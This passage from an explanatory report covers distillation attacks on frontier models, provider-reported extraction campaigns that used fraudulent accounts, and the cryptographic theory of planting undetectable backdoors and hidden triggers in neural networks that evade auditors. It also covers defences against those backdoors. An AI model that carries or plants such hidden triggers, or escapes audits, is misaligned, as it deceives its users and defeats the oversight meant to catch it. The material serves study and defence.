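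The saving can be very large. Busbridge and colleagues add up the cost of distillation roughly as

3·F(N_S)·D_S + F(N_T)·D_S + 3·F(N_T)·D_T

Here F(N) is the number of arithmetic operations that a model with N parameters needs to process one token, which is about 2N for a large model. The three terms are the operations needed to train the student, run the teacher on the student's data, and train the teacher. Take a student with 7 billion parameters that learns from 10 billion tokens, and a teacher with a trillion parameters that learned from 20 trillion. Training the student takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, running the teacher takes 2 × 10²², and training the teacher took 1.2 × 10²⁶. The thief avoids training the teacher, which took almost 6,000 times as many operations as the other two steps combined.

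These results don't carry over directly to the theft of a frontier model. The teachers in the study were small, the students had access to full probabilities, and a low loss on web text isn't the same as skill at programming. The finding that ordinary training catches up also assumes plenty of real text. Detailed solutions to hard problems are much scarcer than ordinary web text, so distillation may keep its advantage longer for skills that depend on them.

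### With and without the exact reasoning

Hosted reasoning models usually don't show users their full reasoning. On 20 November 2026, OpenAI described an internal study of how much a student loses by not seeing it. Each training run started from the same pretrained student. One version learned from what users can normally see: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's exchanges with tools. Another version had access to the teacher's exact reasoning.

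The teacher's examples came from programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better after a first round of fine-tuning. After further training, it did better only with the maximum computing tested, and fell behind the other student with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that the further training was reinforcement learning and that the computing was the inference budget, meaning how much a student may compute while it answers. It describes the result more loosely, as an advantage that persisted "at higher inference budgets".

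OKDIARIO reports which student did better but not by how much. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. That is reasonable if the thief stops after fine-tuning or can let the student think for a long time. But the student without the exact reasoning did better in some test conditions, so hiding the reasoning didn't reliably produce a weaker copy. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want its models' reasoning to look worth protecting.

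The length of the students' outputs might explain the reversal. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) note in *Compress-Distill* that long reasoning traces encourage students to write long outputs. A student trained on long traces could run out of budget before it reaches an answer, while a student trained on summaries reaches one sooner. With a larger budget, the extra reasoning may start to help.

Griot and colleagues shortened the traces before training. Two open-weight teachers each produced about 283,000 correct traces, and two other models compressed them to between 8.6 and 21 per cent of their original length. The students then needed 12 to 30 per cent as many training tokens as with the full traces. Distilling a provider's summaries is different because the provider can write them to leave out what a student would need, while the compressing models could read the whole trace and keep whatever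 seemed useful.

A final answer is useful to an attacker even without a summary. If the teacher answers a mathematics problem with just "42", the attacker can use that answer to mark the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning, even though it doesn't show how to solve the problem. The student has to find its own reasoning that leads to 42, which may differ from the teacher's. This works well only if the student already succeeds occasionally, because if every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce.

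### Style and substance

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) cast doubt on whether small models trained on ChatGPT's answers were almost as good as ChatGPT, as many seemed to be that year. According to Lu, student models can pick up their teacher's style and confidence without necessarily becoming as accurate.

A student learns a teacher's tone more easily than its facts because training minimizes the average loss over all tokens. Tone shows in almost every sentence, so the student gets thousands of chances to learn it, while a fact may appear only once. If a 500-token answer contains one date, a student that gets only the date wrong still has a low average loss. And if the student doesn't know the date, training it on confident answers may teach it to guess confidently.

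Later work used better data and mostly distilled skills that a student can't fake by imitating its teacher's style, such as solving unfamiliar mathematics problems. Lu cites successful distillation for mathematics, science and extracting information from medical notes. DeepSeek trained its students on complete solutions that had passed a correctness check, so the data included the steps as well as the final answers. Distillation can therefore copy more than style. The 2023 result still matters for factual knowledge, because a student can't learn an obscure fact from its teacher if none of the teacher's answers mention it.

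A student's improvement doesn't always come from the teacher. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) found that a financial reasoning model that learned from its own outputs scored as high as one that learned from a more advanced teacher. This is a single study of one field, and their company, CTGT, has a finance model to promote. But it shows why a fair test of distillation needs to include a student that learns from its own outputs. Without one, testers could easily credit the teacher with abilities the student already had.

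### Good students that disagree with their teachers

A student can be as capable as its teacher and still have low fidelity, meaning that it often gives different answers. If the teacher answers a fraction a_T of questions correctly and the student a fraction a_S, and each question has one right answer, then they must agree on at least

a_T + a_S − 1

of the questions. When both are 90 per cent accurate, they agree on at least 80 per cent. When both are 60 per cent accurate, the guaranteed agreement is only 20 per cent, so two equally good models could disagree on four questions out of five. Disagreement can be this common only because the questions are hard. If both models were almost always right, they would almost always agree.

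*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton et al., 2021) found that fidelity is hard to achieve with image classifiers. Students could make very different predictions from their teachers even when they had the capacity to match them perfectly. In one experiment, the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. Students in this situation often predict new examples better than their teachers do because they fail to copy them. When a large teacher is much more accurate than the student, though, copying it more faithfully tends to make the student more accurate.

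Later papers differ on how closely fidelity and capability are related. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measured how often students chose the same top answer as their teachers. Students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation, though agreement never reached 100 per cent. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) studied language models and found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between students' performance and their agreement with the teacher.

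The results are less contradictory than they look, because the second paper measured something different: how many words and phrases the replies shared, and how close they were in meaning. Two students can solve an equation correctly by different methods and share few sentences. Even small differences add up over a long reply. If two models have a 95 per cent chance of choosing the same token at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that they write the same 200-token reply is less than 1 in 25,000, though both replies could be right.

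Most thieves need only task accuracy, so they can accept a student whose answers differ from the teacher's. A company that wants a cheap programming assistant needs code that passes its tests, even if the teacher would have written different code. Obfuscating the teacher can't prevent this kind of copying, because queries are enough to train the student.

### What the student has to bring

To train a capable student, an attacker needs a good base model as well as the teacher's outputs, because fine-tuning starts from abilities the student already has. DeepSeek's students, for example, began as Qwen and Llama models that other companies had trained. The capacity gap suggests that a weak base can also limit how much a student gains from a better teacher.

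The attacker needs well-chosen prompts too. The student gets no examples of a skill if no prompt calls for it, and the easiest prompts teach it only what it can already do. Even good outputs don't always help. Interconnects reports many cases where data from a particular teacher unexpectedly made a student worse, and calls the choice of data a research problem.

Distillation takes a lot of data, but a company can afford it. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model that the Interconnects author worked on, came to about 20 billion tokens, and he considers ten times as much reasonable. At the price of $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, 20 billion tokens from a teacher would cost $200,000, less than a twentieth of the minimum cost calculated earlier for recovering a trillion weights exactly.

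The need for computing power is harder to avoid. The Frontier Model Forum says that a student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the attacker obtains and partly on the computing power available for training. Interconnects argues that reinforcement learning has made computing power more important. Most of the computing power used in reinforcement learning goes to generating the student's attempts, which the student has to generate itself. A teacher can supply examples and mark the results, but an attacker who wants the best possible student still needs enough computing power to generate those attempts.

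## How much distillation has taken from frontier models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all accused outsiders of distilling their models on a large scale. The figures for each campaign are the providers' own claims. The providers can see the accounts and requests involved, but they compete with the companies they accuse, and people outside the providers can't check their counts.

### The campaigns that providers have reported

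Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using its Claude models to improve their own. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed almost four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 1 per cent to DeepSeek.

Anthropic says each campaign targeted Claude's strongest skills, such as programming, using software tools and carrying out multi-step tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

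Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes activity by seven Chinese companies. The table lists its counts beside the earlier ones.

| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
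| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | not named | no count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. DeepSeek, which accounted for very little of the February total, made about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as in its entire earlier campaign.

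Not every exchange became a training example. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research software. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers, and saved exchanges for training. But the counts leave out what companies bought second-hand. SenseTime, for example, trained on transcripts from data vendors. Anthropic also says several of these companies tried to obtain Claude's protected reasoning and sometimes succeeded.

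OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September 2026, describes a smaller campaign, also aimed at protected reasoning, and traces its first activity to early July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* gives OpenAI's count as 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI said the attempts did not necessarily succeed and gave no success rate. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users but attributed only a core group of them to people associated with Moonshot. OKDIARIO reports that by November OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week and attributed some of the attempts to DeepSeek.

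Google reported over 100,000 requests in a single campaign but did not say who was responsible, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

The US government has gone further than the providers. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation. According to MeriTalk, the six companies named in the advisory are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). CyberScoop quotes the agencies' claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that the agencies also allege DeepSeek used distilled data to train its R1 model, which would make its claims about how little computing power it needed false.

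### What the accused companies say

The companies have said little. In July, according to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it was too soon to judge whether Moonshot had trained on his company's outputs. When *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported on the accusation against Alibaba in June, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

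A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the US distillation allegations groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

Anthropic agrees that distillation is a common and legitimate technique. It complains that these companies used fraudulent accounts to get around its terms and its ban on customers in China. The ministry's argument doesn't address that complaint, but Anthropic hasn't published the account data others would need to judge it. A trial might bring out such evidence, but a Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's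 law clearly defines distillation.

### From exchanges to training data

An exchange can be one sentence or a long program, so the number of exchanges doesn't show how much training data a company obtained. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes the Interconnects newsletter, made a rough conversion of the February figures. He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. For the 16.4 million exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax, this gives

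16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

at the low end and 410 billion at the high end. Lambert gives the range as 150 to 400 billion.

Lambert's range would be 7.5 to 20 times the roughly 20 billion tokens used to fine-tune Olmo 3, the open model described earlier. The research organisation Epoch AI put the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1 at 6.4 billion tokens. At the price of $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, the tokens in Lambert's range would cost $1.5 million to $4 million.

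The estimate depends heavily on the assumed length of an exchange. A model that fixes a program with tools may take dozens of short steps, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it counts those steps as one exchange or as dozens. If the average exchange had only 1,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected about 16 billion tokens, which is less than the Olmo 3 set.

Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report are too few to make much difference to its next large model. That is about a fifth as many as the 800,000 worked solutions DeepSeek used to train its smaller models in 2025, so the number alone is not quite enough to support his view. But the exchanges also included grading tasks and rewritten answers to politically sensitive questions, so many of them may not have been worked solutions.

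Lambert's assumption gives much larger totals for the September figures. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, roughly 75 to 190 times the Olmo 3 set. Alibaba probably trained on far less than that, because developers often generate many tokens to produce a few good examples. Still, at this volume, it seems unlikely that a shortage of Claude's answers held its models back.

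### The case that distillation keeps followers close

Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It uses the claim to defend American export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. If Chinese companies caught up by copying, their progress wouldn't show that the controls had failed. The White House has made a similar argument. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost.

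*Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (June 2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the case in the most detail. CNAS argues that gains from distillation build on one another. A student that has learned from a better model's answers can solve more problems when reinforcement learning begins, so it can learn from harder ones. Its developer can then use the improved student to produce better data for the next model. Other Chinese developers can distil the student without using an American service. Distillation also leaves more of the developer's scarce chips free for other work, because the teacher runs on American servers.

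As evidence that this happens in practice, CNAS argues that the accused companies are skilled and face fierce competition, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" to put so much effort into these campaigns for nothing. CNAS also cites a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese AI companies to stop relying on shortcuts, and notes that few firms in China sell expert-written training data, which suggests that developers get it elsewhere.

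The companies' effort shows only that they expected to gain more than they spent. If the February campaigns cost a few million dollars, even a small improvement could have justified them, because training a frontier model costs far more. The other evidence is also indirect. We can't tell from a remark about shortcuts how much the shortcuts helped, and a company without expert-written data might generate its own with the models it already has.

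### The case that it is uneven and not decisive

Lambert accepts that 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but he doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' success. He thinks the benefits vary greatly by skill. A developer with no training method of its own for a skill can gain a lot quickly by copying the best model, but that model's advantage as a teacher fades as others catch up. In February, he thought Claude was unusually good at long tasks with tools and expected it to stand out less within a few months.

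He also thinks large-scale reinforcement learning has made distillation from a stronger teacher less useful, because the student has to generate its own attempts.

CNAS says that having the teacher grade those attempts gets around part of this problem. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude do this kind of grading, and Zhipu later had Claude both write tasks and judge outputs. Lambert thought it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek was using Claude to grade attempts during a live training run, because it had spread its access over so many accounts. But a developer can also collect tasks and grades before training starts.

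Helen Toner takes a position close to Lambert's in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She said that distillation clearly gives Chinese companies a boost, but that public information doesn't show how large it is. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they can follow American companies so quickly. She argued that several other factors matter at least as much, including Chinese scientists' own ideas and the theft of secrets by other means.

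Toner also said that distillation can't steal a model wholesale, and the earlier estimate of the information in a model's answers supports her. That estimate assumed that the copier already has a similar model and learns about 0.1 useful bits from each token. At that rate, Alibaba's 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens would contain 2 to 5 per cent of the information in a trillion 8-bit weights. So the largest reported campaign would fall far short of determining the teacher's weights, however much it improved the student.

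Lambert and Toner gave their views in February and April, before Anthropic published counts more than ten times as large as the earlier ones. The new figures weaken any argument that the companies collected too little data to matter, but not Lambert's argument about reinforcement learning, which doesn't depend on how many answers the teacher model gives.

All these writers think distillation helped, but they disagree about how much of the followers' progress it explains. The published evidence doesn't support the US agencies' claim that distillation forms the core of the companies' strategy. That evidence consists mostly of counts of exchanges, which measure how hard the companies tried to copy but not how much their models improved.

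### Nobody has measured the gain

No published study measures how much of the gap between Chinese and American models distillation has closed. CNAS says a direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the rest of its training data, and the distilled data is scattered across several providers' records. Even with all of these, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

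Comparing finished models doesn't show how much distillation contributed either. According to CNAS, Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than on tests of abstract reasoning. This could be because programming and science are easier to distil, or because Chinese developers spent their limited resources on the skills that customers pay for.

Smaller experiments offer only partial evidence. Epoch AI tested some publicly available distilled models and found that distillation had meaningfully improved their scores on particular benchmarks. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, and that a distilled student can acquire dangerous biological or cyber skills even if the exchanges contain little about those subjects. It gives no scores to support these claims, so readers can't tell how large the gains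 were. OpenAI's study of protected reasoning, described earlier, measured what the exact reasoning added, but both of its students learned from the teacher, so it doesn't show how well a student would have done without one.

### What an unmetered copy would add

All these companies had only query access, and only to models on general sale. Anthropic says it saw no attempts against its restricted Mythos models. Someone had to pay for each token, and the providers closed accounts when they noticed a campaign. An obfuscated copy would answer the same questions without a charge for each token or an account that the provider could close. What the companies gained is therefore a lower bound on what someone with such a copy of the same model could take, if they had enough computing power to run it.

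That condition matters because many of these companies lack chips. Lambert describes distillation through a hosted model as a way to get more computing power, since the provider's machines do the work. Anyone using a local copy must supply that computing power themselves. The trillion-parameter teacher in the earlier example needs about 2 × 10¹² operations per token, so producing 1.5 trillion tokens, the low estimate for Alibaba, would take 3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is only 2.5 per cent of the 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations used to train the teacher.

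However, an obfuscated copy would probably run more slowly than the original. If it needed 40 times as many operations per token, producing the same data would take as much computing as training the teacher from scratch. A smaller data set would be worth producing even with a much slower copy. The 20 billion tokens of the Olmo 3 set would take that much computing only if the copy were about 3,000 times slower than the original.

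## Behaviour that queries do not reveal

Distillation copies a model's behaviour on the prompts someone sends it. A model can also behave in ways that no practical set of prompts would reveal. For some functions, a customer could collect a billion answers and still be unable to predict the next one.

### Functions that look random

The pseudorandom functions mentioned earlier are the clearest example. Each secret key s has its own function f_s, which is easy to compute with the key. Without the key, it looks like a random function R, whose answer to each input is an independent coin flip. If s is a random key of n bits, then for every efficient algorithm A that can query the function,

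|Pr[A^(f_s)(1ⁿ) = 1] − Pr[A^R(1ⁿ) = 1]| ≤ neg(n)

No efficient learner can predict such a function. Suppose one could query f_s and then give the right answer to a new random input 60 per cent of the time. We could use it to tell f_s from R by letting it query the unknown function and then testing it on a new input. It would be right 60 per cent of the time with f_s but only 50 per cent with R, because R's other answers contain no information about the new one. The definition rules out a gap that large.

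Approximate learning therefore fails too. Always outputting 0 is correct on almost every input to a password check, but here it would be wrong on roughly half of all inputs.

A neural network doesn't have to be very deep to compute one of these functions. Some candidate pseudorandom functions need only a few layers of majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1. Two ReLUs can compute the majority of three bits:

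ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

This gives 1 if two or three of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A circuit with four layers of such gates becomes a network with four hidden layers.

That network is hard to learn if its inputs have to be bits, but an attacker who can enter any number might do better. In an earlier example, entering 1,000 in each position in turn revealed a password. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, block this kind of attack by adding two layers. These round each number to 0 or 1, depending on its sign, and make the output zero if any number is too close to zero to round cleanly. Entering 1,000 then has the same effect as entering any other clearly positive number. Someone limited to querying the original function on bits could work out the new network's answer to every query,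 so being able to enter other numbers doesn't help.

The hardness results depend on what the learner can do, but all of them concern polynomial-size ReLU networks and measure accuracy on inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

| What the learner gets | Hidden layers in the hard networks | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate averages over the data | 2 | none |
| Random inputs with exact outputs | 2 | learning with rounding is hard |
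| Exact outputs for inputs of its choice | 6 | decisional Diffie–Hellman |
| Exact outputs for inputs of its choice | some constant number | learning with errors is hard |

Learning with errors is the problem of finding a secret list of numbers from linear equations with small random errors. Learning with rounding is the same problem with rounded results instead of random errors. The decisional Diffie–Hellman problem is to distinguish certain products of secret exponents from random values without knowing the exponents. Cryptographers already rely on all three problems being hard.

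The rows about chosen inputs apply to someone with query access, and they rule out even a rough copy. Chen and colleagues prove that no efficient learner can reliably get the mean squared error down to 1/16. For comparison, always guessing 1/2 for a random bit gives an error of 1/4.

According to the same paper, an efficient algorithm can learn any ReLU network with only one hidden layer by querying it on chosen inputs. But *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves, under another cryptographic assumption, that learning such networks from random inputs is hard if the outputs contain a little noise.

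### Why extraction still works on trained networks

As described earlier, attackers have fully extracted a small network with eight hidden layers, two more than the networks in the hardness result. The two findings are compatible because the theorem only rules out an efficient algorithm that can learn every network with six hidden layers, and one contrived family of hard-to-learn networks is enough to prove that.

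The extraction attacks depend on seeing individual neurons switch on and off. In the contrived networks, the added layers force the output to zero wherever the rounding is incomplete, so the attacker never sees the deeper neurons respond to a small change in the input. Trained networks have no such layers, and most of their neurons switch on for some ordinary inputs and off for others.

Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce a pseudorandom function. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that training is itself a learning algorithm. If training on labelled examples can teach a model a secret rule, anyone with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. Training therefore can't use examples to instil a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from them. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters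 were consistent with this. Training could instil a rule that depended on one secret position in the input, and a defender could reconstruct it. When the rule was an instance of learning with rounding, neither the trained model nor the defender did better than chance.

A network that computes a pseudorandom function would have to get its key some other way, for example from someone who sets the weights directly. This doesn't prove that trained networks are easy to extract, because an attacker doesn't have the developer's training examples and may not know which inputs matter.

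### Triggers that no search finds

A model can be easy to predict on almost every input and still hide a trigger, an input that makes it behave differently. If the trigger is one input in 2¹²⁸, a random test has the same chance of finding it as a random guess has of matching a 128-bit password.

A guided search for a trigger phrase does no better than random guessing if inputs close to the trigger get ordinary answers. Search methods usually change a prompt slightly, keep the change if the output moves in the wanted direction, and repeat. This would find the phrase quickly if the model reacted a little more strongly to each correct character, but not if the model compares the whole phrase at once, because a guess with one wrong character then gets the same answer as a guess with every character wrong.

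A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, without the bank noticing.

Digital signatures make this possible. The holder of a secret signing key can produce a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody without the secret key can forge one. The company treats part of each application as a message m and the rest as a possible signature z. It adds a signature check to the honest model h:

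h̃(m, z) = the company's chosen answer if z is a valid signature of m, and h(m, z) otherwise

To use the backdoor, the company replaces z with a valid signature. Every application has a triggered version, but without the signing key no efficient algorithm can find an input on which h̃ and h differ, even with access to the model's code. Seeing triggered applications doesn't help an outsider make new ones, because each signature is valid only for its own message. The construction works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist.

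Someone who reads the code could still notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues considered hiding it with obfuscation but found the guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation too weak, because it covers only programs that compute the same function, and h̃ and h compute different ones.

They also built a backdoor that stays hidden from someone who can read all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of cosines,

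h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

in which the trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the outer weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ so that adding a secret vector k to the input changes every gᵢ·x by almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the model's decision. Telling the doctored gᵢ from honest ones is as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

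This backdoor has weaknesses that the signature version doesn't. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k, then use it on any other input. The proof also covers only networks whose first-layer weights stay as the trainer drew them, whereas ordinary training would adjust those weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports backdoors in deep networks that no algorithm could detect, even with unlimited computing power. It also cites work that uses indistinguishability obfuscation to hide backdoors in some neural networks and language models, but describes such obfuscation as still far from practical.

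The bank could try to disable the backdoor without looking for it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the outputs. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the original and the triggered input get almost the same answer. The method needs only queries, so someone with an obfuscated copy could use it. But they would have to know roughly how large the change is, and too much noise makes the model less accurate.

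### What a defender can do with the trigger in hand

Detection should be easier once someone uses the backdoor, because the defender then has the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this situation as a game about functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker picks an honest function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
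3. The attacker picks a function f* that gives the wrong answer at x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, along with the function's full code, and has to say which.

The trigger's randomness matters because an attacker who could choose the trigger x* could pick two functions that differ on it and call either one honest, which would make defence impossible.

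The defender can win by relearning the function. They collect up to about 1/(5ε) examples of the function's answers, few enough that probably none of them is for an input on which f* differs from f. They train a new function on those examples and compare its prediction at the suspicious input with the actual answer. They repeat this with new examples and take a majority vote.

A defender with unlimited computing power loses with probability roughly proportional to d·ε, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For yes-or-no models with a trillion 8-bit weights, d is at most 8 × 10¹². If the trigger is one input in 2¹²⁸, then ε is 2⁻¹²⁸ and d·ε is at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁶, so the defender would almost never lose.

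In practice, a defender has to relearn the function in a reasonable time. Christiano and colleagues prove that this defence works for every class of functions that can be learned efficiently from random examples. They also prove that efficient defence is impossible for general circuits, assuming that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

The proof gives the attacker a pseudorandom function whose key can be "punctured". A punctured key computes the function everywhere except at x*, where the correct answer still looks random to whoever has the key. The honest f is an obfuscated program containing the full key. Now compare two other programs:

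- The first contains the punctured key and the correct answer at x*. It computes the same function as f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.
- The second is the backdoored f*, which contains the punctured key and the wrong answer at x*. The defender can't tell which answer is correct, so this program looks just like the first.

The defender therefore can't do better than guessing when telling f* from f, even with the trigger and all the code. So indistinguishability obfuscation can hide a difference between two functions, but here only because nobody could predict the correct answer in the first place.

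That limits what the theorem implies for language models, because people can usually tell whether a model's answer makes sense. If a trigger makes a programming assistant delete a customer's files, the customer can see that something is wrong without a proof. Finding the trigger before anyone uses it is harder.

Access to a program's internals can make defence much faster than relearning. Take a decision tree that reads bits, and suppose the suspicious input ends at a leaf a steps deep in the honest tree and b steps deep in the backdoored one. At most a + b bits decide whether another input reaches the same two leaves, and the trees disagree on every input that does. So

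2^−(a+b) ≤ ε

and if ε is 2⁻⁸⁰, a + b must be at least 80. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of ending 30 or more steps deep. The leaf in the backdoored tree is therefore almost always more than 50 steps deep, and the defender can spot it by running the tree once and counting steps. Someone with an obfuscated copy might have no steps to count.

### Watermarks and auditors

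A developer can use a trigger legitimately, for example as the kind of watermark that Barak and colleagues thought could survive obfuscation. For a language model, the developer might choose a random 128-bit string and make the model answer it with a particular sentence. If a suspicious service answers the string with that sentence, it is almost certainly running a copy of the model.

A thief with ordinary weights might notice the check for the secret string and remove it. In a well-obfuscated copy, the thief would have trouble finding it, and queries wouldn't reveal the string. But the watermark identifies only copies of the file. A student model trained on the original's answers wouldn't contain it, because none of those answers would include the special sentence that the string triggers.

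The same protection would help a developer or a dishonest employee hide a harmful trigger from an auditor. An auditor who receives only the obfuscated copy can test how the model behaves on ordinary inputs, but can't rule out that it behaves differently on an input nobody has tried.

The auditor could ask to inspect the model before obfuscation. They would then need to check that customers receive the same model, which they could do by repeating the obfuscation with the developer's random numbers and comparing the files. This would expose a signature check added after the inspection, but not a backdoor that is already undetectable in the weights.

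Kaneko's result is more encouraging for defenders when a trigger enters a model only through the labels of its training examples, because a defender with enough labelled examples, including triggered ones, can learn the rule too. But an auditor usually has no triggered examples, and if the trigger is a single random phrase, they would have to find it before they could learn anything about it.

### Abilities that stay out of a student

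A student model trained on a teacher model's answers might not learn an ability that never appears in those answers. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models that had "unlearned" an ability, meaning that further training had stopped them from showing it.

One set of experiments used a model with 100 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the ability to remove. An "oracle" model trained only on the English text served as a comparison. In another set, the model had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

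They first trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. Then they trained both on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle did. A third model, which started from random weights and was also trained to match the oracle, learned it about as slowly as the oracle. So models that give nearly the same answers can differ in how easily they gain an ability, and a customer who can't retrain them couldn't tell.

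A real developer has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues next suppressed the ability with three standard unlearning methods. They distilled each suppressed model into a student with the same architecture but random starting weights. The students kept the wanted abilities and were much harder than their teachers to retrain in the suppressed one. Some were almost as hard to retrain as a model that had never been trained on the unwanted material.

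Students resisted relearning less well when unlearning had left traces in the teacher's answers. In arithmetic, the best method left the teacher 80 per cent accurate on addition and subtraction and 1.3 per cent accurate on multiplication and division. Another method left the teacher 62 per cent accurate on the first pair and 6.8 per cent on the second, and that teacher's student was less resistant to relearning.

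Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model instead of replacing it. If θ is its list of weights and N is a list of random numbers, the student starts from

(1 − α)·θ + α·β·N

and learns to imitate the undamaged version. A larger α destroys more of the hidden ability but makes the repair take longer. At its strongest, this matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. It also required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

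The researchers then used the method to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. The altered model relearned the material more slowly, but its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 4.88 per cent on average. They attribute this drop to the short repair, which used 0.015 per cent as much text as the model's original training.

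These experiments suggest that a thief's student model won't pick up an ability that the teacher model never shows. But a real thief usually starts from a capable base model rather than random weights, and that base model may already have the ability. Also, if the teacher refuses some dangerous requests but answers others, its answers still show the ability.

### Preferences that pass through numbers

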